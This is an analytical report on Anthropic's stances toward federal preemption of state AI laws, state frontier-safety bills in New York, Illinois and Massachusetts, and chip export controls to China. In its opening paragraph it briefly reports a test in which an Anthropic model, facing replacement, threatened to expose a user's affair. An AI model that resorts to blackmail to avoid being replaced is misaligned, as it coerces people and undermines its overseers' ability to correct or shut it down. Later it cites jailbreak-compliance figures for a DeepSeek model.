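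Amodei then called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. As evidence of the danger, he described a test in which Anthropic's newest model, facing replacement, threatened to reveal a user's affair. His argument about speed is an objection to the ban's length, so it also applies to Blackburn's five-year version but would hardly apply to a six-month pause.

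Amodei's stronger objection was that a moratorium without a federal plan would give the country "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy to fall back on. This objection applies to a ban of any length, but only until Congress passes a national policy, and Amodei went on to propose one.

Dario Amodei wanted the White House and Congress to write a transparency standard. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and disclose what they were doing about the risks they found. Congress could use the information to decide whether to go further. Like SB 53, which came later, the standard would have required little that Anthropic was not already doing.

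He thought that until then states should pass laws that were "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". A national standard could later supersede them.

Anthropic's trade group, TechNet, had asked the Trump administration for nearly the opposite, a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Amodei and TechNet both expected national standards eventually but disagreed about what states could do until then. That difference is large if Congress is slow, and Wiener noted in 2024 that Congress still had not passed a national privacy law six years after California passed its own. According to Obsolete, Anthropic's own submission to the administration did not mention preemption.

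The essay did not make clear which state laws the federal standard would replace. Suppose Congress had passed Amodei's standard in 2025, and a state then wanted to require independent auditors to check developers' safety tests. The state could do so if the standard replaced only state disclosure laws, but not if it replaced state rules on frontier safety in general. Amodei's wording fits the narrower reading slightly better, because the state laws he discussed were about transparency. But he also wanted states to avoid prescriptive rules, and a mandatory audit is fairly prescriptive.

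### Who noticed the condition

Anyone who read the essay, or even a full news report of it, could see the condition. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) noted it within five days in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. They work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies and focuses mostly on harms AI is already causing, so they stand somewhat outside the safety community. They welcomed a prominent industry voice against the moratorium, but warned that Amodei's proposal pointed towards a federal standard, written by the industry, that would supersede state law.

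Brennan and colleagues cited facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on police use, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began supporting mild versions. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that relied on optional audits and consultation. Brennan and colleagues expected a transparency standard to have a similar result. They agreed with Amodei that disclosure was urgent, but thought it far too little in exchange for the states' power to ban harmful uses or require testing before release.

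Their title claims that weak regulation is as bad as none, which goes further than their argument. A weak disclosure law that leaves states alone is better than nothing, because it gives regulators and the public information they would not otherwise have. The danger they identified comes from combining a weak law with preemption, which can be worse than having no federal law because it takes away powers states already have.

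The Institute for Law & AI (2025) replied more generally to the case for federal-only rules. It answered three commentators, including Dean Ball, who supported a ban on state AI laws because he expected a uniform federal regime to follow. The Institute accepted that uniform national rules are usually better law. But it treated this as a rule of thumb, to be dropped when it stops serving its purpose, and thought AI safety in June 2025 was such a case. Amodei was on the Institute's side, since he would not give up state laws for a federal regime that did not yet exist.

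Criticism also came from the other direction. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, argued that Anthropic, an established firm, was asking for rules that would reduce its competition. Anthropic did stand to gain from a rule it already met. That is a reason to check its proposal carefully, but it doesn't determine whether states should lose their powers for ten years.

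Other readers saw only a shortened version of the essay. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee quoted it in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, starting at "But a 10-year moratorium is far too blunt an instrument" and stopping after the sentence about the worst of both worlds. The extract omits Amodei's sympathy for the moratorium's aims, which came just before it, and his offer to let a federal standard supersede state laws. Obsolete's summary kept the sympathy but left out the offer. Someone who read only these versions could easily have thought Amodei opposed preemption in general.

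Anthropic stated the condition openly afterwards. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the company said that transparency rules would ideally come from a single national standard, and that it opposed blocking state laws "if the federal government fails to act". In October, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, called a uniform federal approach "preferable to a patchwork of state laws". He also described the moratorium as "a single proposed amendment" with which Anthropic had respectfully disagreed. That description understates the dispute, because the moratorium was part of the bill that the House passed, and an amendment later removed it.

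People could approve of the essay in June 2025 without trusting Anthropic. The realistic alternative was a long ban on state AI laws with nothing in their place, so anyone who wanted rules on catastrophic risk had good reason to prefer Amodei's position. They would be giving Anthropic credit by default only if they went on to assume that it would defend state powers against a federal law it liked. Brennan and colleagues avoided that mistake by reading the text and asking who would benefit from it. They were weaker on the realistic alternative, because they compared Amodei's standard with bans on the worst uses, strong antitrust enforcement and limits on data collection, none of which Congress was likely to pass.

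### How much did Anthropic contribute to the defeat?

Anthropic had been working against preemption before the essay appeared. On 30 May, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had been lobbying members of Congress to vote against preemption, citing two people familiar with the matter. One person said White House officials had complained about the company's efforts at a recent meeting. Anthropic declined to comment. The sources are anonymous, and either could have been close to the company, but the report is still better evidence than Anthropic's word alone. Only the company's word supports Amodei's claim, in his October statement, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million.

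Albergotti doubted, though, that Anthropic's lobbying would make much difference, because the moratorium already faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts. It also had many other opponents, including 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, had organised more than 140 civil society organisations against it, and Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide, was lobbying against it for the Future of Life Institute.

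The votes in doubt were Republican. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators opposed the moratorium because they thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and others because it put popular broadband grants at risk. Blackburn was concerned about children's safety online and consumer privacy. These reasons explain the result without any influence from Anthropic. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's side credited governors, attorneys general, and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress, but not Anthropic. Politicians have reasons to thank governors before a technology company, so the omission proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

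Amodei's essay most likely helped the moratorium's opponents by undermining the impression that the industry was united. Microsoft and Meta treated the moratorium as a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents could cite the essay to show that the head of a leading AI company thought the moratorium was a bad idea, though it would probably have failed without the essay.

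### The second round

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass, and Trump endorsed the idea. The opposition took much the same form as before. Demand Progress (2025) and other groups wrote to congressional leaders on 19 November in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA*. California's attorney general followed two days later, and then 280 state lawmakers, as MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025) reported. By 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, was telling reporters that supporters were looking for another route, according to Belanger's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (2025).

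In a letter that day, a coalition of whistleblower groups including Transparency International U.S. (2025) supported a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers but refused to accept it in exchange for preemption. If Congress cancels the state laws that companies might violate, employees have fewer violations to report and no state enforcer to act on their reports. Amodei's offer of a transparency standard has a similar weakness, because publishing a developer's test results does more good if some government can act on them, and under preemption only the federal government could.

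Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal agencies. It required the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds that included interference with interstate commerce. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*, it exempted state laws on child safety, certain laws on data centres, and the states' own use of AI. It did not exempt state laws on catastrophic risk. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single federal rulebook, in a framework that had no legal force of its own, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026).

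Anthropic's role in this round is much less clear, because the company made no known public statement on the defence bill or the order comparable to the June essay. Around the time the defence-bill attempt failed, Amodei was in Washington meeting administration officials and senators from both parties to repair relations with the White House. Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* listed AI policy and export controls among the subjects, and a company spokesperson stressed that Anthropic shared Trump's aim of winning the AI race. Amodei may have argued against preemption in those meetings, or he may have decided to avoid another dispute. The second attempt failed without a visible campaign by Anthropic, which is one more reason not to give the company too much credit for the failure of the first.

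### A higher price in June 2026

Anthropic addressed the subject again on 10 June 2026 in its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal testing and auditing rules. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) summarised Anthropic's position as a call not to block state laws unless Congress passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks.

Anthropic (2026) argued in its framework that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" the framework proposed. Even then, federal law should displace only state rules on functions it has expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Courts should resolve doubtful cases in favour of the states, and companies that complied with the federal rules would get no immunity from state lawsuits.

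Under the clause, if a model passed the federal tests and later helped somebody carry out a biological attack, victims could still sue the developer under state law, and passing the tests would not by itself protect the developer from liability. Colorado could also keep enforcing its discrimination law. But if California thought the federal tests for biological weapons were too easy, it could not require harder ones. The preemption is therefore narrow, but it limits what states can require on the subject the safety community cares about most. Its narrowness helps people who worry about discrimination or deepfakes more than people who worry about catastrophe.

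It is unclear how strong the federal law would have to be. The framework offers a range of options for the power to stop a dangerous model, including a lighter version that policymakers could start with. But the preemption clause requires a federal law to match the framework's "strongest measures", which should mean a real power to block deployment. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quoted the announcement as requiring a law "at least as strong as the framework". A law built from the lighter options might meet that standard without meeting the one in the preemption clause.

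Even on the weaker reading, this was far more than Anthropic had asked for a year earlier. Amodei explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later. By 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity, and he thought it was time for binding rules like those for aircraft. This is consistent with his 2025 description of transparency as a way for Congress to learn whether it needed to do more.

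It also shows the weakness of the 2025 offer. If Congress had accepted it on the broad reading, states would have lost their power to regulate frontier safety in return for a disclosure law. A year later, Amodei considered disclosure inadequate. States could not have required more, and Congress would have had to legislate again, which by his account can take several years. On the narrow reading, the damage would have been smaller, because states could still have required testing or audits. Brennan and colleagues had warned of roughly this danger in June 2025, when transparency was still Anthropic's main request.

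By mid-2026, at least one safety-minded lawyer was judging preemption by the federal duties offered in exchange. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author identifies as "an AI safety guy", treated the draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan as a bargain in which Trahan accepted broad preemption and Obernolte accepted federal duties that the author considered consequential. Assessing such a bargain requires comparing those duties with the state powers lost, whichever company supports it. Readers could have made the same comparison with Amodei's essay in 2025, when the federal duties on offer were much lighter.

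## How did Anthropic act on state bills outside California?

Several states went ahead with regulating AI while Congress argued over whether states could regulate it at all. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that more states were doing so by June 2026, six months after Trump had warned them not to. Anthropic took public positions on bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. It criticised New York's bill three months before it endorsed SB 53, and in 2026 it supported bills in Illinois and Massachusetts that were stricter than SB 53.

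### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores finished a first draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers for comments, then did the same with a second draft in December, according to Newsio (2025). He published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June. The safety community also gave him feedback, and he spoke at one of its events that spring.

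Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in June. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and banned them from releasing a model that posed a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025). SB 53, which Anthropic later endorsed, has no such ban, so New York's bill was much stronger on this point.

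Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, responded to the bill on X. He said that Anthropic had given feedback and that the bill had improved, but he still had several complaints:

- Some key definitions were too broad or unclear for a company to know how to comply.
- A developer with a deficient safety plan might get no chance to fix it before the state took action.
- The definition of a safety incident was also too broad, and the 72-hour reporting deadline too short, so companies would report too much and lose sight of the serious cases.
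- The state could apparently impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which Clark called a real risk to smaller companies.

Clark wanted any state law to focus narrowly on transparency, and would ideally have had one rule for the whole country.

Bores replied that parts of this were misleading. The bill covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for a final training run, and courts normally reserve the largest fines for severe violations. He said financial companies already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and the bill required only a short first report. He also thought it odd that a company so vocal about threats to public safety had left them out of its comments.

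Bores was right about smaller companies. Clark may have meant companies smaller than Google, but most readers would have thought he meant startups, and Bores complained that lobbyists were already using startups to attack the bill.

They had a more genuine disagreement about whether companies should have a right to correct their mistakes before being penalized. With that right, if a developer's safety plan left out any testing for cyberattacks, the state would have to point out the gap and give the developer time to add the tests before penalizing it. This is fair to a company that misread an unclear law, but it also lets a careless company do nothing until the state notices, which is why Bores called the idea effectively toothless. Industry groups asked for much the same right in California.

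Clark did not mention the ban on releasing dangerous models, although his demand for laws focused on transparency would have ruled it out.

His comments also helped people who wanted no such law. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quoted his complaint about definitions and stressed that it came from a company known for supporting regulation, which made it more persuasive than it would have been from a company that opposed every AI bill.

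Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder version in December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment said it harmonised directly with SB 53, including its "trust but verify" approach. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* says New York at first passed a requirement for independent audits, which was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. It is unclear exactly when it was removed, since Bores had already amended the bill twice before the June vote. None of Clark's published complaints was about audits.

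Anthropic supported the final law. WIRED later credited the company with backing the first wave of state safety laws, in California and New York, while much of Silicon Valley fought them. That reasonably describes Anthropic's final position but omits Clark's criticism of the stronger bill.

### Samin's charge

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic who writes on the safety community's forums, argued in late 2025 that the company systematically tried to weaken or kill strong regulation while presenting itself as a supporter. This was part of his wider argument that Anthropic's leaders are untrustworthy. He bases some of his claims about state bills on public documents and others on unnamed sources.

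Anyone can check Samin's evidence on RAISE by comparing Clark's posts with the bill. Samin calls Clark's remark about smaller companies a lie. The bill's $100 million threshold shows that the remark was misleading, but Samin only infers that Clark knew it was misleading.

Samin also argues that Newsom's staff would not have counted Anthropic's August 2024 letter on SB 1047 as support, because its subject line did not state a position. Guidance on writing to California officials advises supporters to do this, and Anthropic had done so in its July letter to the legislature ("Support if Amended"). Samin also compared the amendments Anthropic had requested with the final bill, and found that the legislature had granted five in full and three in part and refused only one. By that count, Anthropic got more than the "halfway" that Amodei described. But the count is generous to Samin's case, since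 the final bill kept the customer checks and broad whistleblower rules that Anthropic had wanted to remove or narrow.

Samin's best point is about Amodei's consistency. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Amodei asked for mandatory tests and audits at regular points during training, as well as standards before release. Two years later he wanted states to pass only narrow transparency laws. Samin notes that this would have excluded even SB 1047 with all of Anthropic's amendments. Amodei later explained that the risks were still too unclear for detailed rules. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why he had asked for mandatory tests in 2023.

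Samin's more serious allegations rest on people he doesn't name:

- Anthropic's leaders first told employees that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible, and softened their opposition to SB 1047 only after staff objected.
- The company continued trying to kill the bill after that.
- Its opposition made some allied organisations less willing to spend money supporting the bill.
- In December 2024, Clark urged Representative Obernolte to pursue federal preemption.

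The last of these is the easiest to check because it names both men and gives a month. It also fits Clark's public preference for a single national rule, but that doesn't show the conversation took place, and neither man has publicly confirmed it.

Samin accepts that other AI companies behaved much worse over SB 1047. He thinks Anthropic did better only because it had to look good to its own employees. This could be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, since he can explain any good position Anthropic takes as image management.

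Anthropic has answered only parts of this criticism. In response to Tegmark's accusation about the SB 1047 committees, a spokesperson said the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety. In the December 2026 post translated by 凤凰网, Amodei defended the company's record in California, Illinois and Massachusetts but did not mention New York. Of the state bills, New York's RAISE least fits his claim to have sought the strongest law possible, because Anthropic publicly criticised a strong version after both houses passed it.

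### Illinois requires audits

Illinois went further than California or New York. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's legislature had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 the previous September.

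Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill before the legislature passed it in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Anthropic says it was the first AI company to endorse it, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI had previously supported another Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, later said that this blanket support had been an oversight and that OpenAI had never backed the liability shield.

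Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. A year earlier, Clark had wanted state laws to cover little beyond those two things.

The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315. They argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. NYU Stern found this argument weak, though it resembles Dempsey's argument against the safety standards in SB 1047.

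Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 315, which he considers the strongest such law in the country. His claim has some support from Tech Jack Solutions, a small technology site, which reports that legislators negotiated amendments with Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and Senate Republicans. That suggests real involvement, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's changes made the bill stronger or weaker.

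In Anthropic's favour, the company was by 2026 endorsing a reporting deadline it had twice resisted. The same site reports that SB 315 gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic had asked California for 15 days in 2024, and Clark had called 72 hours very short in 2025.

It is harder to show that Anthropic's support decided the outcome. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5, and Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the House vote was unanimous. A bill with that much support could have lost almost any single backer and still passed. Anthropic may have helped create the consensus during the negotiations, but OpenAI's endorsement probably helped too.

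### Massachusetts proposes independent evaluations

On 24 July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a $575 million economic development package that included AI regulations, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). An amendment to the package, published as *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require three kinds of scrutiny.

A large developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report would cover the developer's public models and any internal model that was materially more capable, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. Each year, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance with most of the law's other safety requirements. At least every 120 days, an independent evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk from the developer's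 models, including whether they could automate AI research in ways that made catastrophe more likely.

In the earlier example, a developer releases a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, with a filter on biology questions. An auditor checking whether the developer has followed its framework would confirm that the developer ran the promised tests and that the filter was running, and the developer would pass. In Massachusetts, an evaluator would also get access to the model, could test whether the filter worked, and would have to say publicly if it disagreed with the developer's risk report. But the amendment would not let the evaluator or the state stop the release because of those findings.

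The evaluator's independence could also be a problem. The amendment forbids financial dependence on the developer, but unless the state finds other funding, the developer would choose and pay the evaluator. Although the payment could not depend on the results, an evaluator that wanted to be hired again four months later would have a reason to be lenient. To reduce this pressure, the amendment requires evaluators to disclose their funding and calls for the attorney general to look for public or pooled money.

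Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, described the Massachusetts plan as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country. The plan also divided Anthropic from companies it had recently agreed with, as The Information first reported in September in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. According to PYMNTS's summary of that report, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI and Google opposed the AI provisions, while Anthropic, Encode and the Secure AI Project supported them. OpenAI asked legislators to consider annual audits like those in Illinois and warned that differing state rules would fragment oversight.

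Fernandez had welcomed the Senate's vote in a post on X, writing that the bill "raises the bar on AI safety" while leaving room for innovation. It was still far from clear that the provisions would become law. The House had passed its own package by 148 votes to 2 with no frontier AI rules in it, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a text since 30 July. The bill dies if they don't finish by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

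### Amodei's claims about four other states

In the December post, Amodei also wrote that the passage of SB 53 had allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. This report does not confirm his claims about the first four states. He gave no bill numbers or dates for them and did not say what Anthropic had done.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists examples of state frontier bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Amodei's four states are not among them, but this is only weak evidence against him because the list is not meant to be complete. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. So if Anthropic pushed for similar laws in Amodei's four states, it had apparently not succeeded by then. A letter to a committee or a record of testimony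 would confirm that it tried.

### Stricter laws or likely winners?

| Bill | Main duty | Anthropic's public position | Outcome | Safety advocates' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | June 2025 version: safety plans and a ban on releasing models with catastrophic risk | Critical in June 2025; supported the final law | Signed in December 2025 in a milder form close to SB 53 | Forum critics defended the June version against Clark |
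| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Endorsed before passage in May 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 | The Secure AI Project took part in negotiations |
| Massachusetts, Senate AI provisions | Independent evaluation every 120 days, plus an annual audit | Praised the Senate's version in July 2026 | Still in negotiation in December 2026 | Encode and the Secure AI Project support them |
| Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana | Stronger than SB 53, according to Amodei | Amodei said in December 2026 that Anthropic had pushed for them | Not confirmed here | Not confirmed here |

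Across these bills, Anthropic increasingly supported stricter laws, and it tended to support bills that were likely to pass. It moved from defending narrow transparency laws in June 2025 to supporting audits in the spring of 2026 and frequent outside evaluations that July. Its support for the Illinois bill is weak evidence that it would fight for a contested bill, because OpenAI supported the same bill and hardly any legislators opposed it. The New York law that Anthropic eventually supported was also much easier to accept than the one it had criticised.

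Anthropic's actions in Massachusetts are better evidence that its position really changed. The company supported a stricter rule than its main rivals would accept, in a state where one chamber had passed nothing like it. But its public support consists mainly of a post on X, whereas the Secure AI Project wrote to the negotiators. If Anthropic is also lobbying the House to accept the provisions, that would be stronger evidence than the post.

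Anthropic has not yet publicly backed a particular state bill that would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The June 2025 version of RAISE would have prevented such releases, and Anthropic criticised it. Amodei now says the company will support state and federal bills that let regulators delay or block a release on safety grounds.

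## Is Anthropic's support for chip export controls a safety position?

Since January 2025, Anthropic has argued that the United States should keep advanced AI chips out of China. Unlike the state bills, export controls mostly restrict chip makers and Chinese AI developers, some of which compete with Anthropic. The safety argument for the controls is that if Chinese developers fall further behind, American developers can slow down and make their models safer without losing their lead. Anthropic did not make this argument in full until 2026, and parts of it are still in doubt.

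### How the controls work

Companies may need a licence to export chips above performance thresholds set by the US Commerce Department, and their chances of getting one depend on the destination country. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has designed products for China that stay below the thresholds. According to Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the US government had barred the H100 from China since its release, but Nvidia could sell a modified version, the H800, until new rules banned that too in October 2023. As of January 2025, he wrote, Nvidia could still sell the H20, which is less efficient for training models but more efficient for running them.

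The rules have changed several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other rivals stayed largely shut out. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Trump later agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a 25 per cent cut for the government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). By January 2026 the Commerce Department had changed its licensing rules to make sales of the H200 and a rival AMD chip possible, as Analytics India Magazine reported.

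The controls also cover the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company can train a model on banned chips by renting time in a data centre in Southeast Asia.

### What Anthropic has asked for

In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, published an article calling for stronger controls. A few weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones at lower cost, and people began to doubt that the controls worked. Amodei replied in his DeepSeek essay that the controls now mattered even more and that the government should also ban the H20 chip.

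Anthropic repeated the request in its March 2025 submission to the White House, as Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported. In April it backed the diffusion rule and asked the government to lower the number of chips that middle-group countries could buy without a licence. In June Jack Clark (2025) asked a House committee for stronger controls on computing power and for limits on exporting certain model weights. In written answers published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), he listed export controls first among three ways Congress could advance international AI norms.

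That September, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned from China or another restricted region, wherever they operate. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate in December that no other frontier developer had done so. When the US government moved to allow H200 sales to China, Amodei compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported.

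Anthropic's requests became broader in 2026. In May, its paper *2028* asked the government to act against smuggling, Chinese use of overseas data centres, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's September essay asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. In November, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

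Anthropic's reasons changed more than its requests did. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei worried about military power. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a while, and that AI might then help build smarter AI and make the lead permanent. That is a reason to use a lead to go faster, and he did not mention slowing down. The May 2026 paper was still mostly about rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party, but it added that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing. Amodei did not connect the American lead to a deliberate slowdown until September.

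In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. That view is reasonable, but it means Anthropic's early support for controls was mainly a national security position. Washington had adopted the controls for similar reasons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden-era policy partly to a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance.

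### The argument about time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already connected a lead with safety in 2024. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warned that a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution, and wrote that "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." Anthropic's version has four steps:

1. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, and China cannot make enough good ones, so tighter controls slow Chinese developers.
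2. The American lead grows.
3. American companies can slow down for about as long as the lead lasts before Chinese developers overtake them.
4. They use the time to find out how their models go wrong and to fix them.

Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one. American companies could then pause for about six months without falling behind. If export controls stretched the gap to 18 months, the companies could pause for a year and still be six months ahead. Amodei wrote in September that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead". Shultz (2026) quotes and criticises this passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

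In December 2026 Amodei estimated that export controls, action against model copying and better security at AI companies could together gain a year or two. He had written in September that this much extra time for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But the estimate covers all three measures, so chip controls alone would presumably gain less time.

The argument also holds only if it would be more dangerous for Chinese developers to reach the frontier first. Shultz complains that Amodei implied without evidence that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. Anthropic had offered some evidence in May, when it said that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cited a US government centre's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests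 under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures show weaker protection against misuse but are much less informative about loss of control, and Anthropic itself noted that more Chinese researchers were worrying about AI risks.

Even if Anthropic is right about that, the plan works only if the controls hold Chinese developers back, American companies use the lead to slow down, and China does not react in a way that cancels the gain.

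### Have the controls held China back?

The evidence is good for chips and much weaker for models. According to an analysis of company plans that Anthropic cited, Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have also said that a shortage of computing power is one of their main constraints. In his 2025 answers to the House, Clark cited DeepSeek's founder as saying that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power to match American results. The production figures suggest that the shortage is real, although Chinese executives who want to buy American chips have a reason to exaggerate it.

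The gap between American and Chinese models has not obviously grown. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 model was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months". These are rough estimates of different things, and the second is only a minimum. Still, one would hope for a clearer difference after another 16 months of controls. China might have caught up completely without controls, but nobody can observe that.

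In its May paper, Anthropic blames evasion, citing federal charges over $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips diverted to China and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Amodei had written in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The server case falls between those figures, and prosecutors found it. The rented chips in Southeast Asia are the larger problem for his argument, because renting them requires no smuggling.

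Developers can also get around the controls through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. This gives them some of the benefit of the chips that trained the stronger model without owning them. In July 2026 Anthropic told an American audience that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. If so, a ban on chip sales delays Chinese developers less than the difference in computing power suggests. Anthropic replies that distillation also needs a lot of computing power, so having fewer chips would make it harder too.

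All this supports Anthropic's view that tighter controls would slow China more than current ones do, but it isn't enough to determine whether the extra delay would be two months or twelve.

### Would American companies spend the lead on safety?

Export controls do not make American companies slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with each other, and a company that is two years ahead of China may be only two weeks ahead of an American rival. Until they coordinate, these companies can use a longer lead over China to race each other. To address this, Amodei's September plan calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

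Anthropic has also described the American lead as something to keep. In the hopeful scenario of its May paper, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing because companies with more chips can run more experiments and use AI to speed up research. American developers in this scenario release models with sudden large advances, and nobody seems to be slowing down.

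Time that American companies spend on safety work reduces the lead the country can use for military advantage or bargaining. If they spend 12 months of an 18-month lead this way, six months remain. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. That could be true only if export controls slowed Chinese developers at least as much as the pacing slowed American ones.

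The United States may not need a bigger lead over China to adopt ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, and estimates that the safety community's concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. On those numbers, the United States could already require audits and safety tests and still keep its lead. Tighter export controls would matter mainly if it wanted a much longer slowdown, of the kind Amodei began to propose in September.

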